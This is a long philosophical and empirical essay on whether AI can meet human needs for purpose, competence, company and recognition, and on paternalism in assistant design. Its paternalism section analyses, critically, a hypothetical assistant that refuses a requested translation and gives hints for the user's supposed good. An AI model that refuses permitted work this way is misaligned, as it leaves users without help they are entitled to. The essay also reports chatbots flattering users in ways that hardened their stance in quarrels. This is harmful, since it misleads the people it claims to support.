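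David Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, thinks people worry too much about losing meaning. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn for the better that averts disaster.) He points out that meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. An event that once seemed important in someone's life may stop mattering, and people forget public quarrels within a few years. He also thinks that only a minority find their work meaningful. Many others enjoy the company but not the tasks, and he suggests they could have that company without the work in an improved version of village life.

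Bostrom asks what makes a purpose genuine and finds that utopia might lack it, while Chapman starts from what people actually find meaningful and expects them to go on finding things. The historical cases mostly support Chapman, since neither the courtiers nor the Ju/'hoansi seem to have been short of things to care about. But both groups still faced necessities, such as the courtiers' need to stay in favour with the king, so they are weak evidence about a world without any. Chapman also expects readers to object that village life is constricted, and a bookish boy in Boston's West End, which was a kind of village, would have found it so.

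### Removing the need

Bostrom supposes that human nature would become "fully malleable", and he told Clearer Thinking that people might have to give up some of their values. One way to deal with a lack of purpose would then be to remove the desire for it. Suppose a retired nurse feels restless and useless, and a safe treatment removes her wish to work towards anything. Afterwards she is calm and enjoys her days.

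A need can be lasting even if a treatment could remove it. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot, and they get scurvy without it. If doctors could give everyone a working gene for making it, nobody would need it in their food any more, but the sailors who died of scurvy would still have needed it. A lasting need has to persist when a person's circumstances change, but not when the person's constitution changes, because hardly any human need would meet that standard.

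A treatment would have to remove the need for purpose, not only the desire for it. In the same example, the gene would prevent scurvy, while a drug that only stopped sailors from minding their bleeding gums would leave them to die of it. If the nurse came to harm after her treatment, perhaps because she stopped looking after herself, then she still needed purpose and had only stopped wanting it. If she stayed well, whether the treatment had cured her depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would say it had. Someone who thinks worthwhile aims are good in themselves would say she had lost something good, even though she could no longer miss it.

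Her satisfaction afterwards cannot decide between them, because Khader's test relies on the person examining her own preference, and the treatment has altered the values she would use to examine it. It makes more sense to ask her beforehand. Frankfurt's addict may well want to be rid of his craving, and curing him would then help him by his own standards. The nurse may not want to stop missing her patients, because she thinks missing them is part of having cared about them. If so, the treatment would not help her by her present standards, even if she later thanked the doctor. A man who works himself ill because he cannot bear to feel useless might reasonably want a milder form of the same treatment.

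There is more reason to be wary of removing the need for recognition. A servant who no longer minded his employer's contempt would stop complaining about it, to the employer's benefit. On Fraser's account, the servant would still be suffering an injustice, but he would have lost one of the main motives for ending it. The wish to be useful also matters to other people. As long as machines sometimes make mistakes, somebody has to care enough to check their work, and people without that wish are unlikely to do so.

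## What AI systems in use show about these needs

People already go to AI systems for comfort, advice and praise, and many have jobs that AI can partly do. Researchers have begun to study how this affects them. Most use self-determination theory, so they know more about autonomy, competence and relatedness than about purpose, structure or recognition.

### Simulated people in distress

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, August 2026) compared how well four large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, support the three needs of self-determination theory. In every conversation, a caregiver in Britain who had just learned that a relative had dementia asked a model for help.

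The caregivers were seven fictional characters, written by the researchers to differ in resilience, coping style and how much they resent being told what to do. One of the models, GPT-4.1, played all seven. Each of the four models advised each character, in 28 conversations in total. A newer model, GPT-5.4, then rated the conversations on a questionnaire about how far the adviser had supported or frustrated each need. The table gives the average scores for support, from 1 to 7, and an overall score that subtracts frustration from support.

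| Adviser | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 | 5.14 | 5.10 | 4.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 5.86 | 5.05 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 | 4.38 | 4.52 | 3.52 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.86 | 1.73 |

These scores are GPT-5.4's ratings of transcripts in which the caregiver is simulated, so they don't measure any effect on a human being. The simulated caregiver has no relative and no needs, and bad advice cannot harm her. A panel of psychologists would give better ratings, but they would still be rating conversations with a fictional person. If real caregivers took part and GPT-5.4 remained the judge, the scores would only be its estimates of how they felt.

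Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that a character may seem calmer only because the model playing it has picked up the adviser's tone. They also note that GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as one of the advisers, although it did not rank that adviser first. They did check that the characters were consistent, though a consistent character may still be nothing like a real caregiver. Other models, reading only the conversations, estimated the traits the researchers had specified with a correlation of 0.78, which fell to 0.41 when the researchers left the traits out of the instructions.

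The advisers differed clearly in how well they supported the needs, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much the characters' distress fell. This result would be worth testing on people, because if real caregivers responded the same way, a designer could raise a model's score for supporting needs without making anyone feel better. However, with only seven characters, the study could easily have missed a difference.

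The most useful findings are the word counts. All four models wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the caregiver, in turns averaging about 280 to 590 words. People under acute stress can take in very little, so such long turns are a fault whatever one thinks of simulated needs. The models also tended to propose solutions before learning much about the situation. Newer models may not share these faults.

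Trials with human patients are a better guide to whether chatbots help. Fonseca and colleagues cite the first trial of a generative AI chatbot that experts had adapted for therapy. Patients who used it had fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders than patients on a waiting list. Like the Rohingya trial, this trial gave the comparison group nothing to do instead, so it doesn't show whether patients needed a chatbot or would have done as well with any regular conversation.

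### What users report

Shao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education*, surveyed 206 engineering students at an American university who often used chatbots. The students thought chatbots helped most by relieving the frustration of feeling incompetent. They saw less benefit for their autonomy and the least for their relationships with classmates and teachers.

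A chatbot can make a student feel less incompetent without making her more competent. If she is stuck on a circuit problem, she will feel relieved whether the chatbot explains it well enough for her to do the next one alone or just gives her the answer. In the second case the chatbot is a pseudo-satisfier of her need for competence, and she may not find out until the exam that she can't solve such problems herself. The survey recorded what students thought chatbots did for them, so it can't distinguish these cases.

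*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 what it means to depend on a chatbot. They described using one constantly, using it to save effort, handing over tasks to it, and losing abilities, which left people feeling inadequate. Seventy-four said they felt dependent, yet this group's scores on existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction, did not indicate dependence.

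The 74 were more likely than the others to say they used chatbots to improve their abilities. They were also somewhat more likely to say they used them to manage their feelings, but at least half of them disagreed that they did. Their dependence seems to have had more to do with competence than with company. This fits Nussbaum's point that people may lose abilities they do not use. But Milton and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not test people's abilities, and a student who already doubted herself may have handed over more of her work for that reason.

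Other people do look to chatbots for company. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions about using chatbots for emotional support. People liked that they could write anonymously at any hour, without being judged or burdening anyone. Some used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a real person. Other Reddit users sometimes encouraged this reliance and sometimes challenged it, for example by arguing that a chatbot was confirming someone's delusions.

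Huang and colleagues sorted these uses under the three needs of self-determination theory: companionship under relatedness, advice on coping under competence, and questions about faith and the meaning of life under autonomy. They chose the categories in advance, so the fit is not evidence that people have just these needs. Someone who asks a chatbot what her life is for seems to be looking for purpose, and a designer working only from the three needs might not notice this.

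Structure appears in this research mainly as a support for competence. Shao and colleagues describe earlier projects in which small robots kept students with attention difficulties company while they studied, directed their attention back to the task and helped them plan their time. A chatbot can also break a problem into steps, but if it replies only when someone writes to it, it does little to structure their week. It may even make the week less structured, because a student who can get help at midnight has less reason to attend the Tuesday class where she used to get it.

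### Loneliness over four weeks

Surveys cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. A four-week trial that Cathy Fang and colleagues published in 2025 comes closer to an answer. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with it. According to Milton and colleagues, longer use predicted greater loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use.

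People in the trial chose how long to talk, so something else may have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. The trial can show whether voice and text have different effects, but its evidence on the effect of heavy use is no stronger than that of any observational study that follows people for a month.

Other results are more encouraging. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to an AI companion as after talking to another person. Milton and colleagues also cite a study in which long-term users grew more attached to chatbots but largely kept up their relationships with people.

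These findings could all be true, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness briefly and still leave people who rely on it lonely. Designers need to know whether that relief makes people more or less likely to see their friends. Researchers could find out by giving some lonely people a chatbot, others a weekly phone call from a volunteer and others neither, then comparing how often each group saw other people a year later.

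### Whether a machine can give recognition

People can enjoy a chatbot's company, as they enjoy a dog's, without feeling that it recognizes or respects them. The best-known argument that a machine's respect could not count as recognition comes from the philosopher Hegel, who described a master and a slave in his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The master wants someone to acknowledge his importance, and he can force the slave to do it. But he sees the slave as little more than a tool, so the slave's opinion is worth nothing to him and the acknowledgement cannot satisfy him.

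Applied to chatbots, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Being recognized means learning that someone else values you.
2. Their approval can only reassure you if you respect their judgement.
3. They must also be able to withhold it, because approval that you would have received anyway tells you nothing about yourself.
4. A chatbot that aims to please approves of nearly everyone, and few users respect it as a judge of people.
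5. Therefore its approval is not recognition.

The third condition is less of an obstacle than it seems, because designers can build a system that withholds approval. Chess programs routinely do this, and a strong player may trust a program's evaluation of a move more than any human's. Learning from the program that a move was good supports the player's sense of competence. But being admired for the move is different, and it is hard to see how a chess program could admire him.

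Recognition also has practical effects that depend on other people. Even if a chatbot could have sincere, well-founded respect for a man who had lost his job, neighbours who avoided him in the pub would still do so. On Fraser's account of recognition as status, these practical effects matter most.

Hegel's argument works less well for the form of recognition that Honneth calls love. A mother doesn't stop loving her son because he wrote a bad poem, and he values her love even though he doesn't have to earn it. But she loves him in particular and wouldn't feel the same about just anyone. A chatbot that is equally warm to everybody offers neither esteem that a person has to earn nor love for that particular person.

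People often say a chatbot makes them feel heard. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people who had described something that was troubling them felt more heard by AI-written replies than by replies from other people, but less heard when told that a reply came from an AI. So the right words can make people feel heard whoever wrote them, but people also care who did. Someone who agreed with Nozick about the experience machine would say that the label let people see what they were really getting.

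The Reddit discussions show a conflict for people who want both a confidant and recognition from a chatbot. They find it easy to confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them, but its approval means very little if it never disapproves of anyone. People find it harder to confide in human friends partly because those friends' opinions matter to them.

### Flattery

Chatbots often flatter users, although their developers usually instruct them not to. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot every poem she writes and it calls each one moving. This praise is a pseudo-satisfier if she still suffers from a lack of recognition.

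In a 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people talked to an AI model about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who had a flattering model became surer that they had been in the right and less willing to patch things up. They also thought its answers were better and trusted it more.

This matters for recognition because apologizing is one of the main ways to regain a friend's good opinion. Cheng's experiment suggests how a pseudo-satisfier could make a need harder to meet, as *Human Scale Development* warns. A man who comes away certain he was right loses his friend's respect, and may then go back to the chatbot for approval. But the experiment measured only what people intended after one conversation, not whether they lost friends.

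Validation is also weakly linked to dependence. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who felt dependent on chatbots were more likely to say they used them for the way chatbots support their thoughts and feelings. Their typical answer was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for everyone else. Validation may make people dependent, or people who get little of it elsewhere may both use chatbots more and value validation more.

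Chatbots can also put people off by claiming too much sympathy. Fonseca and colleagues counted expressions of what they call false understanding, which tend to make people resist advice. Mistral Medium produced nearly three per conversation, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek produced none. If users notice that the understanding is false, they won't even feel recognized.

Praise from a machine is not always a pseudo-satisfier. If a different chatbot correctly tells the poet that two of her ten poems are good, she might send those two to a magazine, where an editor who has never met her prints one. The chatbot would then have helped her get recognition from someone who can give it, though it can't do so itself. A company could compare the two chatbots by randomly assigning users to one or the other for a year, then asking them whether they had shown their work to another person and whether they felt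 respected by the people they knew. Based on the published evidence, indiscriminate praise seems to be a pseudo-satisfier, but nobody has followed the people who rely on it for long enough to be sure.

### Knowing that a machine could do your job

A person's work can lose some of its meaning because of an AI system she has never used. In *Replaceable but Employed*, published in July 2026, the economist Joshua Gans models how this might happen. He assumes that, besides pay, workers value producing something useful and knowing that it depended on them.

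The second of these depends on the value that a worker believes would exist if she did not do the task herself. Gans calls this the perceived fallback, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post that retells the model in detail.

Imagine a translator who writes leaflets for a hospital, each worth 10 points to the patients. Without her, the hospital would use a clumsy translation worth 4, so she can think of the other 6 points as her own contribution. Then a company demonstrates a machine that produces translations worth 9. The hospital keeps her on, and the patients still get leaflets worth 10. But the hospital could now get 9 of those points without her, so her own contribution has dropped to 1, and she has lost most of what made the work feel like hers.

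In Gans's model, the translator now wants more money to do the same job. If her wages rise enough, the hospital bears the cost, and if they rise only partly, she bears some of it. Higher pay compensates her for the lost meaning in the economist's sense, but it doesn't restore it.

The loss also makes it more tempting to replace her. While her work felt meaningful, she would accept less pay for it than for a dull job. Once it reminds her every day that a machine could do it, she may want more pay than she would for a dull job. Work that people used to find meaningful can then be a better target for automation than work they never cared about.

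A company that sells the machine can profit from this. The hospital will pay more for a licence if it gains less by keeping its translator, so the company has a reason to demonstrate the machine in public before selling it. Gans calls the harm to workers a "meaning externality", because the company causes the loss but does not bear it. A hospital that built a machine for its own use would have to take its staff's unhappiness into account. Gans also distinguishes improving the machine, which produces better leaflets, from publicising it, which on its own only makes the translator's work feel less valuable.

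Whether the translator has lost only an illusion depends on whether the machine is new. If it is, her belief about her contribution was true, and her situation has got worse. If it had existed for years without her knowing, her contribution was always smaller than she thought. Gans counts meaning as a benefit even if it rests on false beliefs, but someone who distrusts the experience machine may not be sorry that she found out. The case against the company is strongest when it exaggerates, because she then loses the meaning of her work through a false belief, without anyone getting a better leaflet in return.

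It is also unclear how many people think about their work this way. Most nurses know that if they resigned, the hospital would hire another nurse who was about as good, yet many find nursing meaningful. Perhaps they care about having looked after the patient, not about whether someone else would have done it. A machine that could do their work would make little difference to people like that, unless being replaceable by a machine bothered them more than being replaceable by a colleague.

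### Evidence for Gans's model

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people the same slogans for a public health campaign. They told some people that an AI had written the slogans and others that a human professional had. People who were told an AI was the author found the task modestly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to offer a slogan of their own.

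This is good evidence that who does the work affects how other people feel about joining in, but only indirect evidence for Gans's mechanism. Both groups saw equally good slogans, so both knew that the campaign could manage without their help. People told about the AI may have inferred that it could write a thousand more, which would give the campaign a better fallback. Or they may have liked the idea of working alongside a person, in which case they missed company or recognition. They were also answering a survey and did not write slogans for a living.

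SmarterArticles describes two studies of people at work. In the first, published in 2024, Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev compared industries in twenty European countries. Robot use rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, and this increase was associated with a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. The loss is small for such a large increase, and it came after the robots arrived, so the study doesn't show that a demonstration alone would have caused it. The second study surveyed information technology employees twice. Those who thought AI might replace them tended to overwork and burn out, especially if they found their work meaningful. Gans's model could explain this, but so could fear of losing a job they love.

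The Irish Times' *No, people have not fallen out of love with work* (2026) reports that the share of British workers who told surveys their job was useful to society rose from 54% in 1989 to 73% in 2025, the highest figure on record. Gans expects people to go on believing that their output is useful, so this doesn't refute him. To test his model, researchers would have to ask workers whether it would matter if somebody, or something, else did their job.

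The same article reports that 62% of British workers in 1992 said they had a great deal of say over which tasks they did and how, but only 34% said so in 2024. Much of that fall must have happened before chatbots existed. Someone who finds her job less satisfying than she used to may therefore be missing autonomy, regardless of what AI can do.

How much Gans's loss matters also depends on how much of the meaning of work comes from each of his two sources. *What is Meaningful Work?* (De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti, 2025) used data that followed American workers over time and found that having an effect on other people was the most effective way for a job to become meaningful. If health workers mean by this only that their patients get better, a machine in the background takes little meaning away, but it could take away a lot if they mean that their own work is why the patients get better.

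The jobs exposed to automation, meaning those with tasks that a machine might do, are now often ones that people find satisfying and meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates of exposure with workers' ratings of satisfaction and meaning. In estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. That pattern had disappeared in estimates from 2023, which take language models into account, and the exposed jobs included teaching and therapy. These figures do not show that any teachers have lost their jobs or find their work less meaningful, because they only measure which tasks a machine might do.

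### Who would give up work for money

If a job meets needs that money cannot, we would expect some people to refuse to give it up even for more than they earn. The polling organisation More in Common asked 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about this for Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind. According to SmarterArticles, one in five workers would refuse to leave their job for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. About a third said the work itself was what motivated them.

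A fifth is a substantial minority to refuse a pay rise for doing nothing, but if everyone needed a job and knew it, far more people would probably have refused. The figure fits better with the idea that a job is one of several ways to meet people's needs, and that some people have come to rely on it while others think they could replace it.

The British figures in the Irish Times seem to suggest the opposite, since only 4% of people said they would prefer not to work at all, but the two questions differ. A bus driver could take the 120% and spend his days restoring old buses, which he would call work. He would give up an employer and a timetable but perhaps keep his purpose. He might lose some recognition, depending on whether his friends admired the buses or thought he was living off other people.

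The Collective Intelligence Project, which published *Built on Shared Knowledge*, also asked people to choose between jobs and a guaranteed income. Some could not decide because they associated jobs with purpose and belonging, and a guaranteed income with security and freedom. Their reasonable hesitation suggests that many people already think of a job as providing several different goods.

Answers to an imaginary offer are weaker evidence than the choices of the refugees in Bangladesh, many of whom gave up real money to keep working. The answers show only how much people want their jobs, and people may be wrong about what they would miss. Someone who would gladly take the money might eventually be miserable without work, as Jahoda would predict, and someone who would refuse it might be happy after a few months without a job.

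## Paternalism and who decides what people need

If people can be wrong about what they would miss, designers may be tempted to decide for them. Suppose Tom asks an assistant to translate a letter to his Italian mother-in-law. The assistant could do it in a second, but it gives him hints about the verbs instead, because its designers believe that everyone needs competence and that he will never learn Italian if a machine writes it for him.

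### Kinds of paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

- what they do, or fail to do, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented;
- they do it only because they believe it will make the other person better off, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

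The hints would not be paternalistic if Tom had switched on a practice mode, because he would have consented to them. They would also not be paternalistic if the company withheld translations to sell him a subscription.

Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define. He counts both lying and withholding information that a person has a right to as clear cases of interference. If the assistant falsely tells Tom that it can't translate Italian, it clearly interferes with him. An open refusal is harder to classify. A neighbour who speaks Italian can decline to translate a letter without interfering with anyone, but Tom may be paying for an assistant that the company advertised as a translator.

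Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism, often using an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. If both are true, the soft paternalist would let him cross, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

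A second distinction is between means and ends. A weak paternalist corrects people's choice of means when it is likely to defeat their own ends, for example by making drivers wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist also overrides their ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really cares more about feeling the wind in his hair than about safety.

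How these distinctions apply to Tom depends on what he wants and what he knows.

| Tom's situation | Effect of withholding the translation | Who could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to learn Italian and thinks that reading translations will teach him | Corrects a mistake about means | A soft paternalist, until Tom learns that it won't |
| He wants to learn and knows he should practise, but asks for a translation anyway | Corrects his means against an informed choice | A hard paternalist, even one who would not override ends |
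| He wants the letter to arrive and has no wish to learn | Overrides his ends | Only a hard paternalist who is willing to override ends |

The middle case is less clear than it looks, because Tom may also want to go to bed. If he cares more about sleep tonight than about Italian, he has made no mistake.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards from those mistaken only by an outside standard. He counts the standards of a person's "true" or "ideal" self as their own. This makes it too easy for designers to believe they are only correcting Tom's means. They can imagine an ideal Tom who longs to speak Italian, then impose that imagined Tom's wishes on the real Tom.

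### Who knows the circumstances

People often credit Mill with the view that individuals are the best judges of their own interests. In the review *Against Autonomy*, published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin points out that Mill never said this. Mill made the more modest and more plausible claim that each person cares most about their own wellbeing and knows most about their own feelings and circumstances. Tom, for example, may have foolish ideas about how to learn a language, but he knows that his mother-in-law is having an operation tomorrow and that the letter has to go tonight.

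An assistant may know much more about Tom than a Victorian legislator would have. If it has helped him with forty letters, it may have noticed that he gets the past tense wrong in every one. But it knows nothing about the operation unless he mentions it. It can ask him, and then it relies on his knowledge of his own life, as Mill would want.

Mill thought an even stronger argument against interference was that the public usually interferes wrongly and in the wrong place. People are fairly good at judging conduct that affects them, because they only have to consider their own interests. But when they judge what is good for someone else, they tend to consult their own tastes. Wherever the Puritans were powerful enough, for example, they tried to put down music, dancing and the theatre. A designer who has spent years mastering difficult skills may likewise disapprove of a man who won't practise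 his verbs, and mistake the disapproval for concern.

### The insult

Interference can also be insulting, even if it works. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer houses to reduce temptation, because this treated working people as children. Kantians object that a paternalist treats a rational adult merely as a means to that adult's own good. Tom's Italian may improve, but he may still resent that somebody thought he could not decide for himself.

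This is awkward for anyone who thinks that recognition is a need. On Honneth's account, people respect themselves as responsible equals partly because others treat them that way. A designer who overrides Tom's decision in order to make him more competent may therefore leave him with less recognition. Even if the assistant's praise can't count as recognition and the assistant can't insult him, he can reasonably feel insulted by the people who decided how it would treat him.

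In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that paternalism isn't insulting, because it isn't disrespectful to estimate people's abilities accurately and respond to them. Psychologists have found that nearly everyone makes the same kinds of mistakes, so a law against a common mistake doesn't single anybody out. This is partly convincing, since few drivers feel insulted by a seat-belt law.

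Dworkin replies that anti-paternalism rests partly on an ideal of how adults should live, and evidence that people choose badly cannot refute that ideal. Supporters of democracy think that badly informed people should have the vote, and anti-paternalists likewise think that people who are bad at looking after themselves should still make their own decisions.

### Dictatorship over needs

Anyone with the authority to decide what others need has power over them. In *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983), the Hungarian philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus described Soviet-type states that had this power over nearly everything. A ruling group that chose its own members controlled what the country produced and who received it. The group first justified this by claiming to act for the working class. It also presented the state as a wise, stern and kindly father. People might receive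 a flat, heating and theatre tickets, but they owed these to the state and could not claim them as rights.

According to a review in Partisan Review (1985), Fehér, Heller and Márkus could not conceive of socialism without democracy. They argued that the Soviet bureaucracy had to be inefficient, because its real function was to put off satisfying people's needs. This claim is hard to test, since planners who sincerely wanted to house everyone might also have built too few flats.

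Fehér (1982), in *Paternalism as a mode of legitimation in Soviet-type societies*, found an earlier case in the French Revolution. The sans-culottes, the radical common people of Paris, demanded a powerful state largely because they needed bread. The state they got was murderous, and they were among its victims.

In the Soviet-type states, the same authority decided what people needed, controlled the supply and outlawed organised opposition. It could dominate people without inventing false needs, because people really do need bread and somewhere to live. A correct list of needs would therefore not have protected anyone from that domination.

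An AI company has no secret police, and Tom can always buy a dictionary. The comparison is stronger when people have fewer alternatives. A company that handled someone's letters, job applications and medical appointments could put a great deal of pressure on them, even if it never claimed to act as a parent.

### Deciding for millions at once

A teacher who wrongly refuses to help affects perhaps thirty pupils, and the teacher next door may do the opposite. If a company's assistant withholds answers from 100 million users and this is right for 95% of them, it is still wrong for five million people. Their complaints may be hard to notice among so many satisfied users. A mistaken policy is also harder to detect when it applies to everyone, because nobody can see how people fare without it.

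In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) suggest that designers of mass-market products could define assistance by the common or average life plans of their users. They warn that such a product may help many people while neglecting those who most need help. A product designed around an average can also suit nobody. If half the users want to learn Italian and the other half want their letters translated, a product that translates half of every letter would suit neither group.

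But having many users also has advantages. The company could randomly assign some users to receive hints and others full answers, then compare how much each group learned, which a single teacher could not easily do. The danger comes from applying one judgement to everybody without asking them, and the company can avoid this by using its software to ask each person what they want.

### Conly's case for coercion

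Conly would have the government ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portions and control how much debt people can run up. She begins with a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Anyone would stop him, even if he refused to believe the warning. Conly thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same, because people seriously harm themselves through errors in thinking. Information often isn't enough to prevent this. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked, although most probably wished they didn't.

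She also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between informed and uninformed choices. A motorcyclist may know the accident figures without vividly imagining life after a brain injury. She therefore decides whether to interfere by comparing the benefits with the drawbacks, including the distress of feeling controlled. A review, also called *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her view as means-only paternalism, because she leaves people to choose their own goals.

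Dworkin objects that people often knowingly put other things above their health. The American judge Robert Jackson ignored warnings that he would die sooner if he kept working. He was not mistaken about how to achieve his goals, so stopping him would have meant overriding the goals themselves. Dworkin also asks why the state should punish people who have only been imprudent.

Even if Conly is right, her argument gives little support to Tom's assistant, because failing to learn Italian is not a grave harm. She also wants a democratically elected government to make these decisions, and Tom can't vote out the company's managers.

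Conly's reply to critics who worry that paternalism makes people helpless suits Tom's case better. Following Aristotle, she argues that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. The translation Tom asked for is more likely to leave him helpless than the hints are. There is also a respectable argument for restricting a person's freedom now to protect it later. Mill used a version of it to explain why the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave. But such a contract would take away nearly all of a person's future freedom, whereas a translation leaves Tom free to take up Italian whenever he likes.

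### Nudging and neutrality

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler method they call nudging. A nudge predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A school canteen can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol everyone in a pension and let them opt out. Tom's assistant could show the hints first, beside a button for the full translation.

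Conly calls nudging "the worst of both worlds" because it manipulates people and still leaves them free to choose badly. The complaint about manipulation has some merit, since many nudges rely on people's tendency to accept whatever is in front of them, and people may not realise someone is trying to influence them.

An assistant could avoid much of this by telling Tom why it is showing him hints. The nudge could still work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. But designers should not rely on their own sense of what is manipulative. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people tended to approve of a nudge when the example served their own political side and to object when it served the other.

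Defenders of nudging also argue that designers can't avoid influencing people. If the assistant always translates right away, Tom may never discover that he enjoys writing in Italian. After a year he may truthfully say that he doesn't want to learn. A designer who claims only to be respecting Tom's preferences overlooks that the product helped form them, much as poor options can form an adaptive preference.

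This argument is a good reply to the view that giving people what they ask for is neutral, but it does not justify refusing them. A canteen has to put something at eye level, but it can still sell crisps to people who want them. The designers can also reduce their influence by asking Tom at the start whether he wants to learn, and letting him change his mind.

Their motives also matter. Mill thought that people should generally be free to advise one another, but he was less sure about advisers who make money from advice that harms people, such as the keepers of gambling houses. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its assistant has a reason to favor hints, whether or not they help people learn Italian.

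### A formal model of assistance

London and Heidari built a mathematical model to distinguish helping people from various ways of wronging them. It is based on Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach and starts with a formula:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* is the person's resources, *s* the conditions of their society, *c* their own characteristics, such as skills, and *f* the way they use what they have. The result, *b*, is a combination of functionings. The set of all combinations open to the person is *Q*. The smaller set *Q\** contains the combinations that keep them above a minimum level of every basic capability, such as Nussbaum's ten.

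The model separates a person's considered values, *v*, from passing preferences, *u*. It scores each combination on each of the person's goals separately, so nobody has to decide how much money a friendship is worth. One combination beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The set *M* contains the combinations that no available alternative beats.

London and Heidari then state two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet:

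1. It must not leave *Q\** empty. The person must still have some way of living above all the minimums.
2. For every *b* in *M*, the person must still have some option *b′* with *v*(*b′*) ⪰ *v*(*b*), which means that *b′* is at least as good for every goal.

Suppose Tom's goals are to get on with his wife's family and to learn Italian, and his options score as follows out of 10.

| Option | Family | Italian |
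|---|---|---|
| Send the assistant's translation | 8 | 3 |
| Write the letter himself, with hints | 6 | 7 |
| Send nothing | 2 | 3 |

Sending the translation beats sending nothing. Neither of the first two options beats the other, so both are in *M*. If the assistant refuses to translate and Tom can't get a translation elsewhere, none of his remaining options scores 8 for family. The refusal therefore breaks the second condition, even though his Italian would improve. But if his mother-in-law liked his own clumsy letters just as much, writing one himself would score 8 and 7 and beat the translation. The refusal would then take away nothing that mattered to him.

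The refusal also breaks no condition if another website will translate the letter. The model thus helps explain why a company's market power matters, because a refusal that is a minor nuisance when people have alternatives becomes a serious restriction when they have none.

The model compares what people can do after an interaction with what they could do before it. A company that launches an assistant offering only hints adds to Tom's options, while a company that removes translation from an existing assistant may wrong him, even though he could end up with the same assistant in both cases. Treating the two cases differently seems reasonable if Tom had come to rely on the translations, but otherwise it gives a lot of weight to the order of events.

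### Help, paternalism and domination

In London and Heidari's model, an interaction counts as assistance if it improves people's real freedom to live above the minimums or their ability to pursue what they value on reflection. An interaction that only adds convenience provides a weak benefit.

They allow that paternalism can occasionally be assistance. A man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. London and Heidari think the friend is justified because four conditions hold:

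- The friend knows what the man would choose if he considered it properly, given his own values.
- The man is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The burden on him does not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone.

If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. Tom's assistant might meet the first two if he has said that he wants to learn and does not realise that translations won't teach him. It nearly always fails the third, because it is already talking to him. It can tell him in one sentence that he would learn more by trying, and then he can decide.

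The same refusal could be a different kind of wrong, depending on why the company arranged it and how.

| Kind of interaction | What distinguishes it | Example with Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Improves his real freedom or his ability to pursue his considered goals | Offers hints and translates on request |
| Unjustified paternalism | Limits him for his own good without meeting all four conditions | Refuses to translate although it could explain why practice helps |
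| Coercion | Uses force or threats, without any right to, to narrow his choice | Threatens to delete his old letters unless he does daily exercises |
| Deception | Controls his information to change his choice | Claims that it cannot translate Italian |
| Exploitation | Uses him for someone else's material gain | Withholds translations so that he sees more advertisements |
| Domination | Has enough power to make him do what someone else wants, whatever he values | Controls so much of his correspondence that he has to accept whatever the company prefers |

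London and Heidari regard unjustified paternalism and exploitation as forms of domination, but only the paternalist wants to benefit the person. They want paternalism to be rare, partly because people who think they know another person's values are often wrong.

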